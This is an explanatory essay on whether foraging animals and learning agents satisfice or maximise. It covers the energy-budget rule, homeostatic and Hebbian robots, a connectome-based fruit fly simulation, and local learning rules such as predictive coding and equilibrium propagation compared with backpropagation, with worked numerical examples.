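Suppose a foraging bird needs 10 units of food to survive the night. It can have 8 units for certain, or an even chance of 4 or 12. Both options average 8 units, but the bird will die if it takes the certain 8, so it should gamble. If it needs only 6 units, it should take the certain 8. Under this *energy-budget rule*, an animal should seek risk when its expected intake is below what it needs and avoid risk when it is above.

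For a long series of small finds, the day's total is roughly normally distributed. The chance of survival then depends on how many standard deviations the requirement R lies above the expected total μ:

z = (R − μ)/σ

A lower z means a higher chance of survival. With μ = 8 and R = 10, doubling σ from 2 to 4 raises that chance from 16 to 31 per cent. With R = 6, the same doubling lowers it from 84 to 69 per cent.

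Juechems and Summerfield cite birds that take more risks at dusk, and interpret the amount of food they need as a set point. But a bird that maximised its probability of survival would make the same choices. The rule counts against some other theories. A bird that maximised its average intake would have no preference between the options. One that minimised Keramati and Gutkin's drive would take the certain 8, as the animal that was 3 units short of food took the guaranteed 2.

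Simon's 1955 rule can also lead to the wrong choice here. Neither option guarantees 10 units, so a bird with no time to search further would have to lower its aspiration level. Once that level fell to 8, the certain option would pass, but the gamble would fail because it might yield only 4. So the energy-budget rule fits an aspiration level only if the bird accepts a chance of reaching it without a guarantee.

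An experimenter could distinguish that kind of satisficing from maximising survival by offering a bird two gambles, one that reached 10 units half the time and one that did so 80 per cent of the time. A bird that maximised survival would always choose the second, while one that accepted any gamble with at least a 50 per cent chance of reaching 10 units would take whichever it came across first.

Early evidence for the energy-budget rule was encouraging. In 1980, Caraco, Martindale and Whittam reported that yellow-eyed juncos, which are small songbirds, preferred a fixed number of seeds when they were getting enough energy and a variable number when they weren't. Later results were much less consistent. Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed the field in 1996 and found that animals generally avoided variable amounts of food but preferred variable delays before getting it, a difference the energy-budget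 rule doesn't explain.

Some of the more striking evidence for the rule comes from pea plants. In 2016, Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh split each plant's roots between two pots with the same average nutrient level, keeping the level constant in one pot and varying it in the other. The plants grew more roots in the variable pot when the average was low, and more in the constant pot when it was high. The rule therefore seems to describe some organisms in some conditions, but not foragers in general. A pea plant presumably doesn't compare expected utilities, so the fact that an organism follows the rule is weak evidence about how it chooses.

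The studies of people have a similar limitation. Juechems and Summerfield describe experiments in which gambles paid out, or paid extra, only if the player reached a target. Activity in another part of the prefrontal cortex reflected the target or the player's distance from it. These results show that people's brains track such targets, but anyone trying to maximise their winnings would also need to track them.

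### Can ecologists tell the difference?

Optimal foraging theory assumes that natural selection has led animals to feed in ways that maximise some measure of success. In 1992, David Ward argued that ecologists should consider satisficing as an alternative. The following year, Peter Nonacs and Lawrence Dill denied that it was a real alternative. An animal that stops eating at a certain level may still be maximising its success once the drawbacks of feeding, such as exposure to predators, are included.

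In 2005, Yohay Carmel and Yakov Ben-Haim tried to settle the matter by deriving different predictions from satisficing and maximising. Their satisficing forager chooses the behaviour that can tolerate the largest errors in its assumptions about its surroundings and still provide an adequate rate of intake. They compared this with the *marginal value theorem*, a standard model of when an animal should leave a patch of food to maximise its average intake. The satisficing model fitted better in most of the field studies they examined, mainly because animals stayed in patches longer than the theorem predicted.

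A small example shows why a satisficer might stay longer. Suppose a patch yields 10, 6, 3 and 1 units of food in successive minutes, and the next patch is two minutes away. Leaving after two minutes gives the highest average, 16 units every four minutes, or 4 per minute. But suppose the animal needs only 2 units per minute and is unsure how long the journey will take. If it leaves after two minutes, it will meet its needs on a journey of up to 6 minutes, and staying for a third minute raises that limit to 6.5.

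An optimiser that also takes danger into account could make the same choice. If the risk of each journey counts as a loss of 5 units of food, leaving after two minutes yields a net 2.75 units per minute, and leaving after three yields 2.8. The satisficer is also maximising something, namely the length of journey it can tolerate. The field studies are therefore good evidence against the simplest model of maximising intake, but much weaker evidence against maximising in general.

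Changing how much food the animal needs wouldn't necessarily distinguish the two explanations. If the satisficer needed 3.5 units per minute, leaving after two minutes would become the safer choice, so it should leave earlier when it is hungrier. A hungrier optimiser should also leave earlier, because food is worth more to it relative to the danger of a journey. To tell the explanations apart, an ecologist would have to measure how the animal trades food against danger at each level of hunger, before seeing when it leaves the patch.

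## Local learning in perception-action loops

Watching a foraging animal rarely settles whether it is maximising anything. Researchers who build an agent know how it changes with experience, so they can check whether those changes depend on an overall score. Several groups have built robots and simulated animals that adjust the connections between their sensors and motors without using such a score.

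These agents work in a *perception-action loop*, in which an agent's perceptions affect its actions and its actions change what it perceives next. Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, gives the example of someone running to catch a ball. One strategy is to keep moving so that the ball appears to rise at a constant speed and grow at a constant rate. The catcher then ends up where the ball comes down without having calculated the location. The catcher has to respond to each change in the ball's appearance by roughly the right amount, which a local learning rule can set.

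### Hebb's rule and why it runs away

The best-known local rule comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection gets stronger when activity in one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire. In its simplest form:

change in weight = learning rate × input activity × output activity

The weight is the strength of the connection. The rule does not depend on whether the robot has delivered a crate or hit a wall.

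On its own, the rule lets weights grow without limit. Suppose a neuron has one input with an activity of 1, and its output equals that activity times the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the weight by 1.1. A weight of 1 grows to about 2.6 after 10 steps, 117 after 50 and 13,800 after 100. A stronger connection causes more output, which strengthens the connection further. This is positive feedback, the opposite of what a thermostat does. If activities cannot be negative, the rule also cannot weaken a connection that proves useless.

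*Homeostatic plasticity* counteracts this by strengthening a neuron's connections when it is too quiet and weakening them when it is too active, which keeps its activity within a range. For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs with activities of 1 and 0.5. After each Hebbian step, homeostatic plasticity multiplies both weights by the factor that returns the neuron's output to 1. The weights settle at 0.8 and 0.4, so the more active input still has the larger weight.

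Neither Hebb's rule nor homeostatic plasticity makes behaviour useful unless something else connects the neurons' activity to what the robot needs. For example, a robot could drive in circles all day while every neuron's activity stayed within its target range.

### Learning from a reflex

One possible connection is a reflex that already works. In *Actor-Critic Models of Animal Control*, Wörgötter describes a learning rule of this kind that he developed with Bernd Porr. Their robot starts with a simple feedback loop that makes it back away when its touch sensor hits an obstacle. A range finder detects the obstacle slightly earlier, and the robot can learn to respond to that signal instead.

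The rule is a variant of Hebb's:

dwⱼ/dt = μ uⱼ v′, where v = Σⱼ wⱼuⱼ

Here v is the output that drives the motors, v′ is its rate of change, and μ is a small learning rate. Each uⱼ is an input that a filter has stretched into a trace that outlasts the original signal. A connection whose trace is high therefore gets stronger while the output is rising and weaker while the output is falling.

Suppose the warehouse robot has this rule and drives into a shelf. Its bumper responds two steps after its range finder, and the filter produces these traces:

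| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range finder | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bumper | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The bumper's weight starts at 1 and the range finder's at 0, so at first the output equals the bumper's trace. Between steps 2 and 3, the output rises by 2 while the range finder's trace averages 3.5, and their product contributes 7 to the total. The next step contributes 5. The output then falls, and the next two steps contribute −1.5 and −0.5, bringing the total to 10. With μ = 0.01, the collision raises the range finder's weight from 0 to 0.1. If the bumper had responded two steps before the range finder, the total would have been −10 and the weight would have fallen.

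For simplicity, this example holds the bumper's weight at 1, although the full rule changes it slightly. Each further collision then adds another 0.1 to the range finder's weight. If a weight of 0.5 is enough to make the robot back away before it touches the shelf, then after five collisions the bumper is no longer triggered and the output depends only on the range finder. The range finder's weight then stays at 0.5, because an input cannot change its own weight over a whole trace. The integral of u × u′ is half the change in u², which is zero because u starts and ends at zero.

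The rule does not contain the number 0.5. Learning stops when the robot no longer needs the reflex, much as Simon's chooser stops at the first option that is good enough. The robot doesn't keep looking for the most efficient way to avoid shelves.

Wörgötter reports an experiment with a real robot in an area containing three boxes. The robot never needed more than 10 forward collisions to learn to avoid them. Wörgötter says this is as fast as the best reward-based algorithms, but the comparison relies on another researcher's results rather than a trial on the same robot. The same approach worked for retrieving food, and the resulting behaviour looked like reward-seeking.

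Wörgötter argues that minimising disturbances is usually a different goal from maximising return. Often only one solution gives the highest return, whereas many may keep disturbances to a minimum, so learning to minimise disturbances should be faster and less likely to get stuck. This is a good reason to prefer a goal with many acceptable solutions, but maximising return can also be such a goal. If each collision gave a reward of −1, every policy that avoids all collisions would have the highest return. The rule differs from maximising return in that it never adds up collisions or estimates how many a change in weights would prevent.

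A designer who writes a reward has to anticipate everything that matters to the robot, which Wörgötter connects to Dennett's frame problem. The learning rule needs only the order in which signals arrive. But Wörgötter acknowledges that the reflex implies an evaluation, because it moves the robot either towards something or away from it. If an engineer wired the bumper to drive the robot forwards, the robot would learn to speed up as soon as it detected a shelf. The designer therefore still chooses what the robot avoids, though a reflex may be easier to get right than a reward for everything the robot does.

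### A robot that recovers from inverted vision

In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), Ezequiel Di Paolo used simulated evolution to connect local learning to useful behaviour in simulated robots that seek out lights. Each neuron has a range for its activity, and a local rule changes the neuron's connections only when its activity is outside that range.

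An evolutionary algorithm designed the robots' controllers by repeatedly scoring a population of them and making altered copies of the better ones. The score rewarded a robot for approaching a long series of lights and for keeping its neurons in range. Di Paolo then swapped left and right in the robots' vision, so a robot would turn away from lights it would previously have approached.

Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007) explain in *Toward Spinozist Robotics* how such a robot can recover. The swap disrupts its behaviour, which generally pushes its neurons' activity out of range. Their connections then change until the weights keep the activity in range. Because evolution has linked activity within this range to approaching lights, the robot will probably approach them again, even though it never experienced inverted vision during evolution.

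Recovery is likely but not guaranteed, because the neurons respond to their own activity and not to the robot's distance from the light. Suppose 20 per cent of all sets of weights would keep the neurons in range, and 15 per cent of all sets would both do this and take the robot to the light. A random search that stopped at the first stable set would then restore the behaviour three times out of four. In the remaining cases, the network would stabilise while the robot ignored the light or drove away from it. Battle's mobile homeostat had a similar problem when it spun on the spot near the lamp.

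Evolution has to make such failures rare, because without it, keeping the neurons stable might not help the robot find lights. So maximising a score helped to produce this robot, but nothing in the robot computes the score while it recovers. An engineer could not rely on the robot to recover from every disruption, because a fault that took it away from the light but left its neurons in range would cause no learning.

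The robot must also move for this to work, since its movements determine what it sees next. According to Pak, people adapting to altered perception similarly need feedback from their own actions.

Iizuka and Di Paolo extended the design to two kinds of light, A and B. They gave the network two separate regions of stable activity, and evolution linked one to approaching A and the other to approaching B. While the activity stays in one region, the robot keeps approaching the corresponding light and ignores the other. If something disturbs the activity enough, the connections change and the robot may switch to the other light.

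The evolved robot kept a preference for a while and then switched, without a separate module to store its motivation. Iizuka and Di Paolo treat this as a minimal model of how a preference can come from brain, body and surroundings together. However, the robot doesn't need A or B for anything, and the researchers chose where to place the two stable regions. A robot that needed both power and cooling would have to switch when either ran low, but their model doesn't include such needs.

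### Habits that maintain themselves

Some patterns of movement may persist simply because the agent repeats them. Pak describes an infant with a ribbon connecting one of her limbs to a mobile above. When she moves the limb, the mobile moves, and she develops her own way of playing with it. Physics determines how far the mobile moves for a given pull, but not which pattern of pulls she repeats.

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, compare habits to trails across grass. Each person who walks a trail wears down the grass, which makes the next person more likely to walk there. The idea is close to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's Law of Exercise, which holds that repeating a response to a situation strengthens the connection between them. Unlike his Law of Effect, it doesn't require the response to bring a reward.

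Their model leaves out neurons and works directly with the robot's sensor readings and motor settings, which together make up its *sensorimotor state*. A bacterium with one light sensor and one motor would have a two-dimensional state, and an animal with three chemical sensors and five muscles would have an eight-dimensional one. As the robot moves, the model records a series of nodes:

N = ⟨p, v, w⟩

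Here p is a state the robot has been in, v is how that state was changing at the time, and w is a weight that helps determine how much the node influences later behaviour. Suppose a robot with one light sensor and one motor sped up when the brightness was 0.6 and its speed was 0.2. The node stores this, and the robot tends to speed up again when it is next in a similar state. The more often and the more recently the robot has done something, the more likely it is to do it again.

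Repetition also depends on the surroundings. If speeding up takes the robot around a lamp and back to where the brightness is 0.6, each lap strengthens the next, but if it takes the robot into a dark corner, the robot may never return to that state. A habit in this model is a property of the controller, body and environment together. Egbert and Barandiaran report that such habits formed in simulated robots under certain conditions, in both one- and two-dimensional worlds.

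This is an unusual alternative to maximising return. The model has no reward and no set point for energy or temperature. Instead, the pattern of behaviour itself persists. The drawback is that a bad habit can maintain itself as well as a good one. A warehouse robot that got into the habit of circling a pillar would have no reason to stop when its battery ran low, unless an engineer added a reflex or a drive to interrupt the habit.

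### A fly's wiring in a simulated body

Evolution has already tuned the connections between an animal's sensors and muscles, so researchers can also copy them. A *connectome* is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) built a simulation with 172,433 neurons and about 35.7 million synapses from the connectome of an adult female fruit fly.

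Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the resulting charge, and fires if its voltage rises 7 millivolts above rest. The strength of a connection is the number of synapses times 0.275 millivolts, and the neuron's predicted neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits others. Minnick and colleagues took these settings from an earlier model of the fly brain and did no training of their own, but the earlier modellers had fitted the 0.275 figure so that sugar would activate the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis (mouthpart).

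They first tested 15 pathways outside the body, all with known functions, against written criteria for success. Seven passed in full, including pathways for tasting sugar, detecting an approaching object and grooming with the front legs. The signal generally reached the target neuron if the pathway supplied at least 2 per cent of that neuron's input. For example, sugar on the mouthparts activated the proboscis neuron, but sugar on the legs did not, although it does in a real fly. Shuffling each neuron's targets, while keeping the number and signs of its connections, silenced the proboscis neuron.

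Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to a simulated body and released it in nine arenas containing 32 odour sources, most of them behind walls. They ran 20 simulated flies with each version of the network. The flies with intact wiring reached 95 per cent of the sources, while those with shuffled wiring reached 18 per cent. The flies also needed sensory feedback. When the researchers replayed a fly's leg commands from a slightly different starting direction, the body reached only 2 per cent of an arena's sources on average.

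However, a hand-written rule, rather than the wiring, chose which way to turn. It compared the odour on the two sides of the fly and slowed the legs on the side with the stronger odour. The network's *valence*, the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance, set how strongly the rule acted. For a large difference in odour, the rule multiplied the leg movements on the stronger-odour side by 1 − 0.8 × valence, with a minimum of 0.3. With intact wiring, the valence was 1.41, which gave a multiplier of 0.3 and a sharp turn. Shuffling the wiring lowered the valence to 0.11 and raised the multiplier to 0.91, so the fly hardly turned.

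Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment to find out how much the wiring contributed. The rebuilt fly reached fewer sources than the original, and missed a standard of accuracy set in advance, but shuffling the wiring had a similar effect. Fixing the valence at 1 made the difference between intact and shuffled wiring disappear:

| Network | Sources reached, Minnick and colleagues | Sources reached, Muñoz Arias | Muñoz Arias, valence fixed at 1 |
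|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 30.25 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled | 5.80 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Odour-learning region disabled | 3.45 | 2.7 | 24.8 |
| Random walk | 2.20 | 1.9 | – |

With the hand-written odour rule switched off, the intact fly reached only 1.9 sources, no better than a random walk, although its network still produced the full valence. Minnick and colleagues had similarly found, in a smaller test with three sources, that fixing the valence let flies with the odour-learning region disabled reach all three. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that the connectome computes the turn. The navigation result is therefore good evidence that the wiring can produce a strong signal to approach an odour, but not that it can steer the fly there.

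The wiring did better at simple feedback. Muñoz Arias pushed the leg joints of simulated flies built from the connectomes of a female and a male. Sensors in the leg activated motor neurons that resisted the push, as a feedback regulator would. This reflex survived 39 of 40 changes to the simulated muscles and motors. But without an added controller, neither fly could stand or walk on six legs, and a fly in flight tipped over within a quarter of a second. An engineered controller could make the body walk or fly, with the wiring sending the controller commands such as when to turn.

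Muñoz Arias suggests that the connectome may lack information needed for coordination, since it doesn't record exactly how strong synapses are or how chemicals alter their effects. Differences between the simulated body and a real fly's could also be responsible.

Other researchers train part of the system. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a fly's connectome as the architecture of a controller that learns to move the body (*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*). Training may produce better movement, but it makes the wiring's contribution harder to judge. For example, Minnick and colleagues mention a study in which a worm's connectome made a fly's body walk like a fly after researchers trained a decoder to connect the two.

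### Dopamine with and without an odour

The fly simulation also tested a local learning rule. Flies learn to avoid odours using a brain region called the mushroom body, where neurons called Kenyon cells carry information about the odour to output neurons that promote approach or avoidance. When dopamine signals something bad, the connections from active Kenyon cells to certain output neurons weaken.

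In the simulation, each of these connections keeps a trace that rises when its Kenyon cell fires and fades over about 200 milliseconds. While dopamine is present:

change in weight = −learning rate × trace × output activity

This is Hebb's rule with a minus sign, plus one signal that switches it on for a whole group of connections. The weights stay bounded because they only fall and stop at zero.

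All 20 flies reached the odour source before training, but none did after six episodes of six seconds each in which they foraged in the odour with dopamine present. The valence had fallen from 1.41 to −0.33, so the same hand-written rule now turned the flies away.

Flies that received dopamine without the odour also avoided the odour afterwards, so this avoidance may not reflect learning that the odour is bad. None of those 20 flies reached the source either, and the two groups did not differ reliably in how close they came (P = 0.49). In the simulated network, about two thirds of the Kenyon cells fired even without an odour, so their connections weakened whenever dopamine was present. In a real fly, only 5 to 10 per cent of Kenyon cells respond to a given odour.

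Minnick and colleagues then weakened one class of connections in the odour pathway to 15 per cent of their original strength. They chose this figure before testing its effect on learning, to make the Kenyon cells' responses to odours more realistic. In the adjusted network, none of the 20 flies trained with both odour and dopamine reached the source, while all 20 that received dopamine alone did. The local rule can therefore learn a specific association, but only if the wiring already represents the odour distinctly enough.

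The result also depends on how the researchers read the network's output. When they added up the activity of all the output neurons, instead of subtracting avoidance from approach, and let every connection between Kenyon cells and output neurons change, 19 of 20 trained flies still reached the source. The researchers also supplied the dopamine signal, whereas the network in a complete agent would have to detect when something bad had happened and produce that signal itself.

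### Long delays, competing needs and abstract tasks

All of these learning rules work only when signals occur close together in time. In the fly, a trace that fades over 200 milliseconds falls below 1 per cent of its original strength after one second, so dopamine that arrived two seconds after an odour would have almost no effect. In the warehouse robot example, the range finder's trace has gone by step 6, so the robot would learn nothing from a bumper signal that came six steps after the range finder's.

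A chain of signals might bridge a longer gap. If the robot had a camera that detected the shelf before the range finder did, the same rule could strengthen the camera's connection. But the camera and the range finder would both stay active after the collisions had ended, so their weights would keep changing unless the robot started turning away before the range finder responded. The chain would also need a reliable signal at every stage. If a robot chose a bad route and arrived late ten minutes afterwards, it might have no signals to connect the two events.

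Another difficulty is handling several needs at once. Muñoz Arias switched on all the simulated fly's senses together and tested it in five situations, including foraging, an approaching object and a touch on its antenna. The male fly reliably produced a take-off signal when an object approached. But the foraging flies did not steer towards the odour, and sugar under their feet did not activate the proboscis neuron. The simulation did not include hunger or fatigue, so it didn't test whether a fly could give up food to avoid danger, or when it should.

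Recent work with physical robots has tested existing loops more than it has tested learning. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of simulated animals, describes a 2025 model of a larval zebrafish by Liu and colleagues that reproduces the response that makes a fish swim along with a moving scene. Liu and colleagues altered parts of the controller in simulation, which would be impossible in a living fish, and then built a robot to check their conclusions. This is useful evidence that such a loop can work in a real body, but it doesn't show that a robot could learn the loop.

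Baldini (2026) argues in *Online Adaptation of Autonomous Robots* that robots remain largely confined to factories and other controlled places because they cannot deal with unexpected situations. The systems that learn from reflexes or recover from inverted vision address part of this problem, because they can adapt when a change shows up quickly in a sensor or a neuron's activity. But a task such as planning next week's deliveries has no sensor that detects a bad plan as it is being made and no reflex that corrects it.

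Wörgötter suggests that an agent could eventually develop its own rewards, for instance by treating early signals as good and late ones as bad. It could then use reward-based learning for problems that correlations between signals cannot solve. This is speculation, and such an agent would be learning to maximise those rewards.

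## Local learning rules compared with global gradient training

A robot that learns to back away from shelves may need to strengthen only one connection, from its range finder to its motors. But most neural networks have several layers, so the effect of changing an early connection depends on all the connections after it. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which connections were responsible for a result. Backpropagation solves it with a calculation that runs backward through the whole network, while local learning rules use only the signals available at each connection.

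### Backpropagation in a two-layer network

Suppose the warehouse robot has a small network that estimates how many minutes a trip will take from its distance x. Two hidden units each multiply x by a weight, and the output y is a weighted sum of their activities:

h₁ = a₁x, h₂ = a₂x, y = b₁h₁ + b₂h₂

Let x be 2, with a₁ = 0.5, a₂ = 1, b₁ = 3 and b₂ = −1. The hidden activities are 1 and 2, and the estimate is 3 − 2 = 1 minute. The trip actually takes 2 minutes, so the error is 1.

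A hidden unit affects the estimate only through the output weight that follows it. Raising h₁ a little raises the estimate by three times as much, while raising h₂ lowers it. Backpropagation therefore multiplies the error by each output weight and sends the results backwards, 3 to the first hidden unit and −1 to the second. Every weight then changes by:

learning rate × signal at the unit it leads to × activity at the unit it comes from

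With a learning rate of 0.01, a₁ rises by 0.06, a₂ falls by 0.02, b₁ rises by 0.01 and b₂ rises by 0.02. The new estimate is about 1.45 minutes. Each weight changes in proportion to how fast the squared error would fall if that weight alone changed slightly. A deeper network repeats the multiplication at each layer.

Backpropagation is efficient on an ordinary processor, as Prada, Matsumoto and Mali (2026) note in *SpatialPC*, but a brain or an unconventional chip might not meet its requirements. The network has to store every unit's activity until the backward signal arrives. If it runs repeatedly on its own output, its memory use grows with the number of repetitions. Wu and Ren (2025), in *Local Reinforcement Learning with Action-Conditioned Root Mean Squared Q-Functions*, list two other features that make backpropagation a doubtful model of the brain. It needs synchronised computation,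 since the forward and backward passes have to take turns. It also needs symmetric connections, because the error travels back through the same weights that carried the activity forwards. A computer can read those weights again, but synapses mostly carry signals in one direction, so a brain would need a second set of connections with matching strengths.

### What local rules use instead

The simplest alternative is to send every connection the same signal. In a *three-factor rule*, each connection combines that signal with a trace of recent activity at its two ends:

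change in weight = learning rate × local trace × broadcast signal

The dopamine rule in the fly simulation had this form. A single broadcast can't directly raise one hidden unit's activity and lower the other's, but it can have that effect over many trials if the activities vary at random. Suppose each hidden activity randomly goes up or down by 0.1, and the broadcast signal is the resulting fall in half the squared error. The trace is the random change multiplied by x. The table leaves out x because it is the same for both units.

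| Change in h₁ | Change in h₂ | Broadcast signal | Signal × change in h₁ | Signal × change in h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.32 | 0.032 | −0.032 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.48 | 0.048 | −0.048 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.22 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Average | | | 0.030 | −0.010 |

The averages are in the ratio 3 to −1, the same as backpropagation's signals. But a single trial can change a weight in the wrong direction, as in the first row, where both weights rise although a₂ should fall. In a network with a million units, any one unit's effect is hard to detect among the others, so learning is slow. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992, relies on the same principle. *Unipolar Neuron Networks Trained by Recirculation for Reward-Based Continual Learning* (2026) describes a three-factor rule that includes the REINFORCE estimate, though its designers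 later replaced it with a different method.

*Feedback alignment* sends the error backwards through fixed random weights instead of b₁ and b₂. If both random weights are 1, both hidden units get a signal of 1, which has the wrong sign for the second unit. But the forward weights can adapt. While the estimate is too low, the usual rule for output weights raises b₂ from −1 towards a positive value, which would make the random signal's sign correct. The network no longer needs matching connections, but the error still has to travel back one layer at a time.

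In *predictive coding*, each unit has a value that can differ from what the previous layer predicts. If hₖ stands for the values in layer k and Wₖ for the weights leading into it, the prediction error is εₖ = hₖ − Wₖhₖ₋₁. The network's *energy* is half the sum of all the squared errors. During training, the input and the correct output stay fixed while the hidden values change to reduce the energy:

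dhₖ/dt = −εₖ + Wₖ₊₁ᵀεₖ₊₁

Once they settle, the weights change by:

ΔWₖ = η εₖ hₖ₋₁ᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, and ᵀ denotes the transpose of the weights or activities. In the example, the hidden values settle at about 1.27 and 1.91 instead of 1 and 2. Their errors are 0.27 and −0.09, and the output's error is 0.09. These are again in the ratio 3 to −1 to 1, so the update is close to backpropagation's, but smaller. Each unit responds only to its neighbours, but it still uses the transposed forward weights, so this version of predictive coding still needs symmetric connections.

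*Equilibrium propagation* works for any system that settles into a state of low energy. The system first settles with only the input fixed. Then something nudges its output slightly towards the correct answer, with strength β, and it settles again. For each weight w, the rule compares the two states:

gradient ≈ (1/β) × (∂E/∂w when nudged − ∂E/∂w when free)

If the example is treated as a predictive coding network, a nudge of β = 0.01 gives the hidden units signals of 2.70 and −0.90. Comparing a nudge towards the answer with an equal nudge away from it gives 3.04 and −1.01, which are closer to the exact values of 3 and −1. A physical system, such as a network of adjustable resistors, could settle through its own physical dynamics.

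The forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, trains a network without sending errors backwards through its layers. Each layer has a "goodness", the sum of its squared activities, so a layer with activities 1 and 2 has a goodness of 1² + 2² = 5. Training raises the goodness for real examples, such as an image with the right label, and lowers it for false ones, such as the same image with a wrong label. Because each layer has its own objective, what one layer learns may not help the next.

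### How an agent learns and what it aims at

An agent that learns by local rules can be maximising the same return as one trained by backpropagation, even though no connection has access to the overall score. Three-factor rules, predictive coding and equilibrium propagation can all estimate the gradient of a global objective, so a local rule is not necessarily an alternative to maximising. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) describes a method that builds candidate rules from simple products of local quantities, then learns how much weight to give each product so that the local updates together meet a global target.

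Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, make a related argument about models of animals. Some researchers doubt that the brain represents *value*, the expected return from an action, and prefer policy-gradient models because these choose actions without it. Fox and Loewenstein reply that such models still need value in order to learn. REINFORCE adjusts the policy's parameters θ in the direction:

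Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × (return collected from step t on)

The return in this formula is an estimate of the action's value, and the immediate reward generally can't replace it. If the battery robot, with its original penalty of 5 for leaving the range, is at 20 per cent, working brings a reward of −4 and charging brings −5. A robot that learned from immediate rewards would work, then alternate between 10 and 20 per cent indefinitely. Fox and Loewenstein conclude that value comes from the objective, whichever algorithm is used. A modeller who wants to do without value therefore has to change the objective.

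The reverse is also possible. Gradient training can produce a policy that keeps a variable in range, as it does in deep homeostatic agents. The learning rule and the aim can therefore vary separately:

| | Aims for the highest return | Aims to avoid or correct disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Local learning rule | Wu and Ren's game-playing agents, whose layers each learn from their own error | Porr and Wörgötter's robot, which stops learning when it no longer needs its collision reflex |
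| Global gradient training | DQN, which learned Atari games from the screen | Yoshida's deep homeostatic agents, which learn to keep internal variables near their set points |

The homeostatic agents still maximise a reward during training, so they are regulators only in their behaviour. Wu and Ren's agents are "local" in a limited sense, because gradients run within each layer's module but not between modules. The boundaries are therefore less sharp than the table suggests, but knowing that an agent learns locally is not enough to tell whether its goal is bounded.

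### Deep predictive coding networks

Local rules used to do much worse than backpropagation on difficult tasks. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested several biologically motivated methods, including forms of feedback alignment, and found that they fell far short of backpropagation on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A 2025 thesis, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, still describes training networks of more than ten layers on datasets of this size as the main challenge for predictive coding and other local methods.

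Ordinary predictive coding gets worse beyond about seven layers because most of the energy stays near the output, leaving little signal for the early layers. Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, rescaled the network and trained up to 128 layers, but only on simple classification tasks.
- *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reports accuracy comparable to backpropagation's with more than seven layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of small images in 10 and 100 categories.
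- *A Study of Hidden-State Optimization Order in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) changed only the order in which the hidden values settle. This raised a fully connected network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41.67 to 51.44 per cent.

Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) ran the largest image test in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*. They trained predictive coding networks by nudging the output in both directions, and compared them with the same networks trained by backpropagation. For the smaller tasks, the table gives results from whichever cost function worked better.

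| Task | Network | Error with equilibrium propagation | Error with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 layers | 7.8% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 layers | 30.1% | 30.1% |
| ImageNet, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | 5 layers | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Full-size ImageNet | 10 layers | 33.81% | 32.35% |
| Full-size ImageNet, five guesses allowed | 10 layers | 13.23% | 12.20% |

The full-size ImageNet result is strong evidence that a local rule, equilibrium propagation, can come close to backpropagation on 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The comparison of learning rules is fair because both trained the same networks. The small gap between them might grow with depth, and ten layers is shallow by current standards. The result is less surprising because equilibrium propagation's updates approach backpropagation's as the nudge gets weaker.

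Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, join a few layers into a loop instead of stacking many. The network's effective depth then depends on how long it takes to settle. They compare it with a *deep equilibrium model*, which also runs a small network repeatedly until it settles, but learns from an exact gradient calculated at the settled state.

On CIFAR-10, a loop with 1.5 million parameters reached 91.42 per cent accuracy, against 91.84 per cent for the deep equilibrium model. Computing the output from two layers of the loop instead of one raised accuracy to 93.54 per cent. Salvatori and Forasassi attribute that gain to the architecture, not the learning rule, so it shouldn't count as an advantage of local learning.

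A loop with 105,000 parameters, trained on hard Sudoku puzzles, solved 85.7 per cent of them at the first attempt. When it tried each puzzle 1,024 times with the digits relabelled and kept its most confident answer, it solved 99.3 per cent. A larger version without repeated rounds of correction took longer to settle when a puzzle required more steps of deduction. This is useful because the same network can do more work on harder problems.

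The language results are at a much earlier stage. Salvatori and Forasassi trained a looped transformer with 8.7 million parameters on 48.1 million tokens (words or parts of words), whereas large language models train on trillions. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On simple children's stories, the circular network scored 12.96 and the deep equilibrium model scored 13.33. On Wikipedia text, they scored 110.83 and 112.59, so neither predicts it well. Ordinary settling was too slow for the transformer, so the researchers calculated the nudged state with a more complicated method that took 150 or 400 iterations per update.

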